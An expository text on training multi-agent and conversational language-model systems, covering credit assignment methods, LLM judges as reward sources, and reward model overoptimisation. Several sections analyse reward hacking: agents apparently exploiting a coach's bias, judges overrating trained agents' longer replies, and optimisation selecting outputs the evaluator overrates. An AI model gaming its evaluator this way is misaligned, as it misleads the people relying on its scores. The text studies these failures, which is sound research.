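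Exact Shapley credit requires a score for every possible group of agents: four groups for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Developers can reduce the number of scores needed by sampling only some of the orders in which agents could join the group. Leave-one-out needs only one extra run per agent.

Shapley credit also has a weakness as a training signal, because half the weight in the planner's credit falls on the case where the coder is absent. Training would therefore partly reward plans that work without a coder, for example because they already contain a draft of the report, even though developers intend to use only the full team. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, among comparisons that delete agents, only leave-one-out is guaranteed to give the right training direction for the full team.

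Developers can also compare an agent's message with what the same agent would typically have written. A planner that always writes the same excellent plan then gets zero credit. This is fine for training, because the planner made no choice that training could reinforce, but zero credit would be a poor reason to remove the planner.

### How an evaluator's error moves the credit

Suppose the evaluator overrates the report that the coder writes alone, giving it 0.6 instead of 0.4. Adding the planner then raises the score by 0.3 whether it joins first or second, and adding the coder raises it by 0.4. Their Shapley credits become 0.3 and 0.4, which reverses their ranking. Leave-one-out credit also reverses the ranking, and the planner's credit falls by 0.2, the full size of the evaluator's error.

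The evaluator scored the team's actual report correctly but misscored a report that the full team would never write, so a validation study using the team's normal output would probably miss the error. The Shapley credits still add up to 0.7, so checking their total would not reveal the error either. If the evaluator had scored all four reports 0.2 too high, every agent's credit would have stayed the same, because credit depends only on the differences between scores.

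### Training with leave-one-out credit

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (March 2026) used leave-one-out credit to train a team of two agents. In their method, CCPO, a Thinker writes out its reasoning on a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and answers. The team attempts each problem four times, and the Solver also answers four times without the Thinker. Every answer is marked right or wrong against an answer key. The Thinker's credit is +1 if the team was right and the Solver alone was wrong, −1 if it was the other way round, and 0 if both got the same result.

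Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver gets no leave-one-out credit. Its reward combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets working alone, and the team's result counts for more when the Thinker has recently been helpful.

An idle Thinker therefore starts with a credit of zero, but the training program then compares each attempt at a problem with the average of all four. If three of the Thinker's messages made no difference and the fourth misled the Solver, the three useless messages score above average and training reinforces them.

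The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 maths problems.

| Model | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

CCPO beat the shared reward by 5 to 11 problems. Across all five test sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the results on small sets varied widely. On a set of 40 competition problems, CCPO scored 10 points higher with Qwen3 4B and 12.5 points lower with Qwen2.5 7B. When both agents used the same model and were trained with another algorithm, CCPO scored higher than the shared reward in four comparisons, lower in three and the same in three. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

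Li and colleagues also removed the Thinker after training, and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so the Solver had clearly learned to use the Thinker's messages. They report no such test for teams trained on the shared reward, which leaves it unclear whether CCPO made the Thinker any less idle.

The CCPO paper proves that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the average direction of training unchanged and can reduce noise. The proof compares CCPO with the unmodified shared reward, but the algorithm in the main experiments already subtracts the average result on the same problem. The solo answers don't depend on the Thinker's messages, so they can't show which of the four messages was best, and subtracting a different solo result from each may even add noise.

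The same study tested SEPO, a method that needs less compute, in which the agents rate their own and each other's contributions. The answer key still determines whether the reward is positive or negative, and the ratings can change the reward by at most 0.2. This limits how much an agent can gain by rating itself generously. The results were again mixed.

Ben-Gal and Tong ran a stronger test of whether less noise helps. They trained teams of nine small models on school maths problems, with a selector picking one agent's answer at random. Identical copies of an agent in the same team learned from different signals, so differences in luck between teams could not affect the comparison. Copies trained on their estimated contribution beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At double the original learning rate, accuracy collapsed in four of the ten shared-reward copies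 and in none of the contribution copies. Training on estimated contribution brought no gain in teams of three. The nine agents never read each other's work, so the experiment provides little evidence about planners and coders.

*COSAC* (2026) tested counterfactual credit in a team of four whose members read each other's answers. When the reward required a correct consensus, counterfactual credit reached a final average of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a shared-reward method. The test used only ten science questions.

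### A proposal for crediting single messages

Even perfect credit for an agent doesn't show which of its messages helped. In November 2025, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, proposed a way to divide it further. After a successful run, each agent receives its Shapley credit $\phi_i$. A judge then labels each of the agent's $k_i$ messages +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the message fits the agent's overall contribution, is neutral or works against it. Message $t$ receives

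$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right)$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is its label, $\bar{s}_i$ is the agent's average label and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose the planner has a credit of 0.4 and sends four messages labelled +1, 0, 0 and −1. With λ at 0.25, they earn 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The planner can't increase its total by sending more messages, although a useless message labelled 0 still earns something.

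A failed run has no reward to divide, so the method looks for the first message that took the work off track and trains the agent to prefer a corrected version. Later messages meant to repair the damage can still count as good. To save time, the search repeatedly halves the transcript, so 27 messages need about five checks. But halving is reliable only if a run that goes off track stays off track. If the reviewer repairs one error and the coder later makes another, the search could easily find the second error and miss the first.

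Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and did not test any of this. They prove that the credits for an agent's messages add up to the agent's own credit. They also claim that all the credits add up to the team's score, but this is true only if a team of stand-ins scores zero. In the planner and coder example, the credits add up to 0.7, while the team's score is 0.9. It remains unknown whether a judge can label the messages accurately and whether training on the labels helps.

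Other researchers have since trained agents with Shapley credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes SHARP, a February 2026 method that estimates this credit from a sample of groups. SHARP beat other multi-agent methods by 14.1% on average, but its reward also included the team's result and a score for using tools, so the gain may not come from the Shapley credit alone.

### A coach that scores every action

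*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, January 2026) presents MAPPA, a method that assigns credit directly by having a large language model, called a coach, score every action of a team of smaller models. For each action, the coach receives the agent's role and input, the action itself, and any output or error messages from the agent's tools. It returns a score from 0 to 10, which the training program converts to a number between 0 and 1.

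The coach can give credit for good work in a run that fails. In one example, an agent working on a geometry problem tested one of its assumptions, found it was wrong and dropped it, but then got stuck. The coach gave it 8 out of 10. The coach can also find faults that are hard to see from a final score. Another agent wrote tidy code to prepare medical data, but the code silently discarded the new variables it had just created, and the coach gave it 6.

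MAPPA's data science team shows how the coach assigns blame. A Data Engineer prepares the data and saves it, a Modeler trains a statistical model and saves it, and an Analyst loads both files to make predictions. If the Data Engineer forgets to save the prepared test data, the Analyst's code crashes. A shared score would penalise all three agents equally. The coach instead gets a list of the saved files, with instructions to blame the Data Engineer if the test file is missing.

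However, the coach's rubric also assigns 2 or 3 points to code that crashes because of an earlier agent's failure. The Analyst's average score was between 5.6 and 7.2 at the three points in training that Li and colleagues report, so the Analyst would get an unusually low score for a crash it didn't cause.

The training program adds each action's score to the scores of the same agent's later actions:

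$$A_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t}\left(r_\tau^{\text{coach}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β of 0.01. The program then subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, both calculated over all agents and tasks in the batch. Finally, it updates each agent's own weights with the same kind of clipped update as *MAPoRL*.

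Adding later scores to an action's own score rewards it for what follows, but also favours early actions and long runs. Suppose the Data Engineer's three actions score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Ignoring the penalty, their totals are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8, so the weakest action gets a higher total than the best one. If an agent takes five turns and scores 0.4 on each, its first action gets a total of 2.0, compared with 0.9 for an agent that does the job well in one turn.

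The maths team consisted of a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier, and trained on 512 problems from the American AIME competition. In testing, it made four attempts at each of 30 newer AIME problems and 32 problems from the easier AMC.

| Model | Test | Before training | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% |
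| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% |

These gains are large, but they probably overstate the improvement, because Li and colleagues chose the best point in a single training run separately for each test. The Qwen3-4B agents also learned to write shorter responses. The system cut off anything beyond about 4,000 tokens, so part of their gain may come from staying within that limit. Li and colleagues compared the trained team with the untrained one, so the results don't show that scoring each action works better than giving all the agents a shared score.

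### When the coach scores one kind of task higher

The data science team trained on 64 tasks and was tested on six others. Four were classification tasks, which involve predicting a category, such as whether a patient will have a stroke. Two were regression tasks, which involve predicting a number. In the table, a run is successful if it produced predictions that could be scored. The last three rows show how much higher the coach scored each agent on regression than on classification.

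| | Before training | After 11 epochs | After 21 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification successes | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 9 of 16 (56.2%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Regression successes | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Data Engineer's score gap | +1.15 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Modeler's score gap | +0.51 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
| Analyst's score gap | +1.80 | +1.17 | +0.77 |

The study's headline quality improvement of up to 47% is the relative drop in average error on regression tasks, from 23.2% to 12.3%. That average counts a failed run as an error of 50%. Among successful runs, error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9%, so almost all the improvement comes from two more runs producing predictions.

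Classification success rose and then fell back, while regression success held steady and regression errors kept shrinking. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression. The coach judged each action separately and had no record of its past scores, so it could not detect or correct the imbalance.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from one training run, and the fall in classification amounts to two runs out of sixteen. The Data Engineer's gap grew throughout, but the Analyst's shrank by more than half. The coach's higher scores for regression may also have been justified, since the team was already better at it before training. The rubric's different score limits for the two kinds of task could also contribute. No people rated the same actions, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap was bias.

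It is also unclear how the agents could have exploited such a preference, because they did not choose their tasks. A bonus that an agent gets for every regression task, whatever it does, does not reward one action more than another. But it adds noise, particularly in MAPPA, which compares scores across all tasks in a batch. Comparing only actions on the same task would remove a fixed bonus, but Li and colleagues rejected this because agents receive different inputs on each attempt. A bias towards something the agents can control, such as long answers or a particular way of writing code, would be much easier to exploit.

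### Choosing between the two approaches

Direct scoring is usually cheaper than rerunning the team. The three-agent rent team sends 27 messages per report, so a coach would need 27 calls. Leave-one-out would need three more complete runs of the team, and exact Shapley credit would need seven. For MAPPA's maths training, the coach cost an estimated $50 to $150. Counterfactual credit for single messages requires even more runs. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that tries alternatives to a message and lets the team continue from each. With four continuations for each message, the rent team would need 108 partial runs per report.

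The extra runs can make credit estimates more accurate. In the same study, credit estimated from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with credit estimated from 16, while a model trained to predict the credit reached only 0.29. The comparison somewhat favours re-running, because the reference was also produced by re-running. It also didn't include a prompted coach, which can read error messages and might do better.

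Both approaches can work without an answer key. Counterfactual credit needs a score for the finished result, which could come from a preference reward model, and it needs that score to vary. If the team fails with and without the planner, the planner's leave-one-out credit is zero however good its plan was. A coach can still tell a good plan from a bad one in this case, which makes direct scoring attractive for hard tasks. MAPPA's experiments used ground truth only for the last agent's final action.

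Counterfactual credit cancels any evaluator error that is the same with and without the agent, but not an error that the agent causes. For example, if the evaluator overrates confident reports, a reviewer that makes every report sound more confident will earn credit for it. When a coach scores actions directly, its bias enters the reward for every action. Zhang therefore treats judges' scores as predictions of credit until somebody checks them against re-runs.

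Developers could make this check on a small sample. In the missing-file case, they could supply the file and rerun the Analyst. If the Analyst then succeeded, the coach was right to blame the Data Engineer. A rerun can't show whether people would agree with the score of the finished work, and none of these studies collected human ratings to find out.

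## Training conversational agents on a judge's ratings

None of those credit assignment studies asked people to rate the agents' work, but researchers who train conversational agents have collected such ratings, in one case for the same model before and after training. Their results show how much the agents improved according to both the judge that supplied the training signal and the human raters.

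### Two characters with private goals

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *SOTOPIA*, a simulated environment in which two agents play characters who want something from each other. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality and a secret. Both agents know the situation, but neither can see the other's goal. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. On each turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, take an action, stay silent or leave. The conversation ends when one agent leaves or after 20 turns.

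These agents may want incompatible things, unlike the planner and coder in the rent team. They produce no report to score, so a language model judge reads the conversation and rates each agent on seven dimensions. The last column shows how closely the ratings from the original judge, GPT-4, followed human ratings when language models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What a high score means | Correlation with people |
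|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | The agent got what it wanted | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | The agent gained money or goods | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | The characters ended on better terms | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | The agent behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | The agent learned something new and important | 0.33 |
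| Social rules | −10 to 0 | The agent broke no norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | The agent gave nothing away | 0.22 |

The human ratings came from paid online workers, who scored 200 conversations and agreed with each other moderately well. GPT-4's ratings matched theirs best on goal completion. The correlation for goal completion was also high (0.78) when people played the characters, but the correlations for most other measures fell. When GPT-4 and the workers disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score.

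Goal completion was therefore the obvious choice for a training signal. It measured how well the agents achieved their goals, and it was the rating on which GPT-4 agreed best with people. But the agents in this check had never trained on GPT-4's ratings, so the correlation could not show whether the agreement would hold after such training.

### Imitating highly rated conversations

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used best-of-n selection followed by imitation to train Mistral-7B, a small and now outdated model. For each round of training, GPT-4 generated 100 new scenarios, and pairs of agents held ten conversations in each. GPT-4 then rated the conversations for goal completion, and the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on those with high ratings.

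In behaviour cloning, Mistral learned from conversations between two GPT-4 agents. A filter kept at least the two best conversations in each scenario for each character, plus others that passed a threshold based on average ratings. In self-reinforcement, Mistral learned from the top fifth of its own conversations in each scenario. The best agent went through behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement.

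The researchers tested the agents on 14 scenarios that were hard for earlier models. Each agent held 28 conversations with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 rated each conversation, as did two people who did not know which character the tested agent had played. The table shows average goal completion.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
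| Mistral-7B, self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B, both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

As the judge, GPT-4 rated the fully trained agent almost as highly as the GPT-4 agent, but people put it about a point behind. GPT-4 scored the trained agent about 1.4 points higher than people did, and the GPT-4 agent only 0.6 points higher. The judge and people disagreed more about the trained agent's lead over GPT-3.5, which was 1.50 points according to the judge and only 0.21 according to people.

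Training raised the agent's human rating by 1.40 points but its GPT-4 rating by 2.46, so the gain in the human rating was a little over half the gain in GPT-4's. GPT-4 also became less able to tell the agent's good conversations from its bad ones, as its correlation with human ratings was 0.76 for untrained Mistral and 0.58 for the fully trained agent.

Most of the overestimate appeared with behaviour cloning. Adding self-reinforcement afterwards raised the two ratings by fairly similar amounts, 0.89 for the judge and 0.74 for humans. Mistral may have picked up the style of GPT-4's conversations more easily than the skill behind them, and GPT-4 may have rated it higher for that style. The experiment can't confirm this, because GPT-4 both wrote and selected the conversations that Mistral copied.

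The samples were small. The 1.40-point rise in the human rating narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the trained agent's lower score than the GPT-4 agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). On a larger set of 140 conversations, GPT-4 rated the trained agent 5.34 and the GPT-4 agent 5.92, so their near tie in the smaller sample was partly luck. Luck affects the overestimates less because GPT-4 and people rated the same conversations. Wang and colleagues replaced about 20% of the human ratings because the two raters strongly disagreed.

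People also rated the GPT-3.5 partner's goal completion. The partner scored 2.98 with untrained Mistral, 3.64 with the GPT-4 agent, and 5.55 with the fully trained agent, which was higher than the trained agent's own 4.29. The trained agent and its partner scored 9.84 combined, compared with 8.89 for the GPT-4 agent and its partner. An agent that reaches agreements by making concessions would produce this pattern. It would be a poor negotiator but perhaps a good teammate, and rating only one agent's goal completion cannot distinguish the two.

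### Rewarding each utterance

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the same researchers, replaced the filter with reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted to identify which of an agent's utterances had earned the rating, because a single score for the whole conversation rewards a clumsy opening as much as the offer that led to agreement.

They began with conversations between GPT-4o agents. Once a conversation was over, GPT-4o read all of it and graded how much each utterance had contributed to the result. The utterance's reward is

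$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the rating for the whole conversation and $A_t$ is the contribution of utterance $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent persuades a friend to share the only blanket at a campsite and gets 9 for goal completion. If the offer that won the friend over has a contribution of 1, it earns 9, and a pleasantry with a contribution of 1/3 earns 3. If the conversation had gone badly and scored 3, even its best utterance would earn only 3.

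GPT-4o repeated this for the relationship and knowledge dimensions. The program rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the three:

$$r_t = \frac{\tilde r_{t,\text{goal}} + \tilde r_{t,\text{relationship}} + \tilde r_{t,\text{knowledge}}}{3}$$

An offer that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get 0.6. (The rescaling has to use the range of rewards across many conversations. Within a single conversation, it would cancel out $G$.)

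These labels depend on how the conversation ended, but training requires a score as soon as the agent has written an utterance. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. The loss is the squared error, $(R(s_t, a_t) - r_t)^2$, where $s_t$ is the conversation so far together with the agent's goal, $a_t$ is the new utterance, and $r_t$ is the label. The reward model's score estimates how GPT-4o would rate the utterance's usefulness after seeing the whole conversation.

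The agent, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, first trained by imitating the GPT-4o conversations and then with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the GRPO stage, the agent wrote 16 possible replies at a given point in a conversation, the reward model scored them, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The partner never answered these replies, so in this stage the agent learned only from the reward model's prediction of where each one would lead.

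The next table compares several ways of rewarding utterances. The scores are GPT-4o's ratings of goal completion on the hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as the partner.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The conversation's full score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The full score for one key utterance, nothing for the rest | 6.64 |
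| The score divided among the utterances | 6.74 |
| The score times the utterance's contribution | 7.21 |
| The same, averaged over goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the full score made the agent clearly worse than imitation alone, which supports careful credit assignment. The benefit of combining three dimensions is harder to interpret. An agent trained only on the relationship reward scored 7.24 for goal completion, slightly more than the agent trained on the goal reward itself. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the objectives support each other, but GPT-4o may instead rate friendlier conversations higher on every dimension, including goal completion.

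The combined reward also seems sensitive to which dimensions it includes and how they are weighted. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered goal completion to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability lowered it to 6.30. Using the combined reward model to choose among several replies from the imitation-trained agent, instead of training with it, raised the rating only from 6.76 to 6.85.

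### Labels written with hindsight

The timing of the labels made a large difference. In one version, GPT-4o labelled each utterance during the conversation, seeing only what had come before. The agent trained on those labels scored 6.69, no better than imitation. The agent trained on labels written after the conversation scored 7.81.

Hindsight helps because the value of a remark depends on the reply. The camper's offer to sleep nearer the fire could look like a concession until the friend agrees to share the blanket. Labels written after the reply reflect its effect, so the reward model can learn which kinds of remark tend to lead to agreement.

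Four people checked the labels directly by scoring every utterance in 20 conversations, which is rare for rewards on single messages. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with each other's at 0.72 to 0.93, so the labels reflect human judgement reasonably well, though less closely than another person's would. But the gain from 6.69 to 7.81 is in GPT-4o's ratings, and people did not rate the agent trained on the earlier labels.

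### Testing the claim of no reward hacking

Yu and colleagues say that their improvement does not come from reward hacking, meaning that it appears with more than one partner and more than one judge, and that people see it too. Their human study compared three agents, all built on Qwen2.5-7B, so the scores should not be compared with those for Mistral. Each agent again had 28 conversations. Two of four raters from within the project scored each conversation without knowing which method had produced the agent.

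| Training | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and imitation (*SOTOPIA-π*) | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three rewards (*SOTOPIA-RL*) | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Moving from filtering to reinforcement learning on the goal reward raised the judge's rating by 0.37 and the human rating by 0.39. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the judge's rating by another 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09.

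The correlation rose anyway, because adding the same amount to every score does not affect it. In the 2024 study, the correlation fell. But with 28 conversations per agent, even the rise is uncertain, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.84 for the first agent and from 0.73 to 0.94 for the last.

The human study is too small to settle the question. In 2024, with the same number of conversations, a difference of 1.40 points was not quite significant, so differences of 0.09 or 0.39 could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues report significance tests only for the judge's scores. The judge's averages match those from the full test of 140 conversations, but people rated only 28, so some of the widening gap could come from which conversations they happened to see. People also rated the imitation-trained agent, but the published comparison omits its score, so it doesn't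 show how much reinforcement learning improved on the agent's starting point.

The ratings from other judges are stronger evidence. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B all rated the final agent above the one trained on the goal reward alone, by between 0.56 and 0.90 points. This makes it unlikely that the agent had merely learned to exploit a quirk of GPT-4o. But the improvement was much larger in the ratings of all five judges, including GPT-4o, than in people's ratings, as one would expect if the judges share a bias.

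Length is an obvious possible explanation for the judges' preference for the final agent. The agent trained by filtering wrote 35.5 words per utterance, the agent trained on the goal reward wrote 51.8, and the final agent wrote 76.5. Yu and colleagues present the longer utterances as evidence that the agent had not collapsed into short, repetitive replies. They did not test whether the judges would still prefer the final agent if all the agents wrote messages of the same length. People playing the characters in the original environment used 16.8 words per turn and still reached their goals more often than GPT-4 did.

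The final agent also received higher goal-completion ratings from GPT-4o than the imitation-trained agent did with each of five partners. The gain was 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner, but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results show that the agent had not simply learned to handle one partner. They don't test whether the judge's ratings are accurate, because GPT-4o rated all the conversations.

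Across all 90 scenarios, the score for keeping secrets, which was not part of the reward, fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after reinforcement learning. This is a small change on a scale that goes down to −10, and the original judge agreed least with people on this dimension. But an agent rewarded for warmth and for exchanging information might well reveal more secrets. In separate safety tests, the agent was no more toxic than before.

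The evidence shows that the gains don't depend on one judge or one partner, but not that people would notice the gain from the combined reward. It also doesn't show that people would rate the agent above GPT-4o, because the claim that the agent surpassed GPT-4o rests on GPT-4o's own ratings of 7.17 for the agent and 6.97 for itself. In 2024, GPT-4 rated a trained agent almost level with itself, but people did not.

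### What later studies have checked

Researchers have continued to train agents on these ratings. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), agents practise against copies of themselves and receive one score at the end that combines all seven dimensions. *SAVOIR* (2026) instead uses Shapley values to divide credit for the result among utterances.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each utterance on six qualities, including progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. For each quality, a reward model generates two to four yes-or-no criteria that fit the conversation, and the score is the share of criteria the utterance meets. The weights on the qualities change during the conversation, with more emphasis on rapport early and on the goal in the middle.

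They also reran the *SOTOPIA-RL* method with the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the agent with four partners, ranging from that model to the much newer GPT-5.5. The agent achieved its goal in 48.6% of conversations, compared with 47.4% for imitation alone and 52.3% for their own method. A judge decided these results too, but *SOTOPIA-RL*'s advantage over imitation was much smaller than in the original study.

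People rated 100 of the conversations in *SocialRL*, and their ratings of goal completion had a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's, higher than in any of the earlier studies. But the main results don't include average human scores for the agents before and after training, so this check could miss the kind of gap that appeared in 2024 and 2025.

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the outcome of the conversation instead of collecting more ratings. In one of their scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should present in her place if she can't attend, and otherwise only review a slide. After talking, each agent separately records what they agreed. A program checks that the two records match and fit both agents' private circumstances, and a judge checks that the conversation supports the records.

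Of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion, 36% failed at least one of these checks. An agent that warmly promises to take over a presentation can earn a high rating even when its colleague wanted to give it herself. The ratings also barely separated the newer models. Twelve of the thirteen models averaged between 9.1 and 9.8 for goal completion, but their success rates on the checks ranged from 50% to 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash but succeeded in only 52% of tasks, compared with 83% for Gemini.

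Part of that 36% depends on the second judge's assessments. In a small blind check, human experts agreed with the program every time and with the judge 82% of the time.

Kang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with the program's verdict as 80% of the reward and the judge's as 20%. They wrote each scenario in two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, so that they could credit single turns. After every turn, the training program asks the agent for the plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. Once the private fact is available to the agent, a turn earns extra credit if the plan fits its own version of the scenario and the plan from the other version doesn't fit that same version. If Leo would offer to present in both versions, he hasn't used what Maya told him and gets no extra credit.

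This raised the success rate from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 25.0% when the same reward was given only at the end. The goal rating, which was not used in training, rose from 7.47 to 7.83. Two experts compared 24 pairs of conversations without knowing which agent was which, and found the trained agent more helpful in 8 and the untrained one in 5. The program's checks show that more of the trained agent's plans would work, but 24 pairs are too few to show that people prefer that agent.

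## How training exploits an evaluator's errors

The agents trained on *SOTOPIA* gained more in their judge's ratings than in people's. Selecting outputs with high scores favours those the judge happens to overrate, so a gap like this can arise even if the judge isn't badly biased.

### Why high scores come with large errors

Suppose each report's score is its true quality plus a random error unrelated to the quality. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected quality of a report with score $s$ is

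$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When reports' quality and the evaluator's error vary equally, a report that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula behind this example to describe the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

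Under this formula, the score overstates a report's quality, but a higher score still means a better report. Choosing from more reports would therefore improve quality by less than the scores suggest, but would never reduce it. For quality to fall, some errors must be unusually large or occur mainly in bad work. Suppose one report in 1,000 contains a sentence that earns top marks regardless of its figures, and that these reports are poor. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight reports would select one of these 0.8% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it also makes the policy more likely to write the sentence.

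### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how quality rises and falls as optimisation continues. This would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores and recorded how the gold model's score, which they treated as true quality, changed.

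They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from where it started, using $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n selection leaves the model's weights alone, but it still changes which outputs the client is likely to receive, and its KL divergence has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

True quality, measured from a starting level of zero, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

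$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the evaluator's errors eat into it. The two methods have their own values of both. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, best-of-n gives these results:

| Outputs to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
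| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is 1.35 and quality is 1.35 − 0.3 × 1.84, or about 0.80. Quality peaks at around 43 outputs. A developer who generated 1,000 outputs would get a worse answer than one who stopped at 16, although the evaluator would give it a higher score.

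Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and its score overstated its quality by almost the same amount.

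Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a given KL divergence can be too much for one method and harmless for the other. The usual KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance the true quality was no better than without it. This result may depend on the training settings.

### What later work confirmed and revised

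Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall more than either exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

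The 2022 study found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much quality varies among the original model's answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand, so, ignoring $p$, a thousand times as many comparisons would double the useful KL divergence and raise the greatest possible gain by about 40%.

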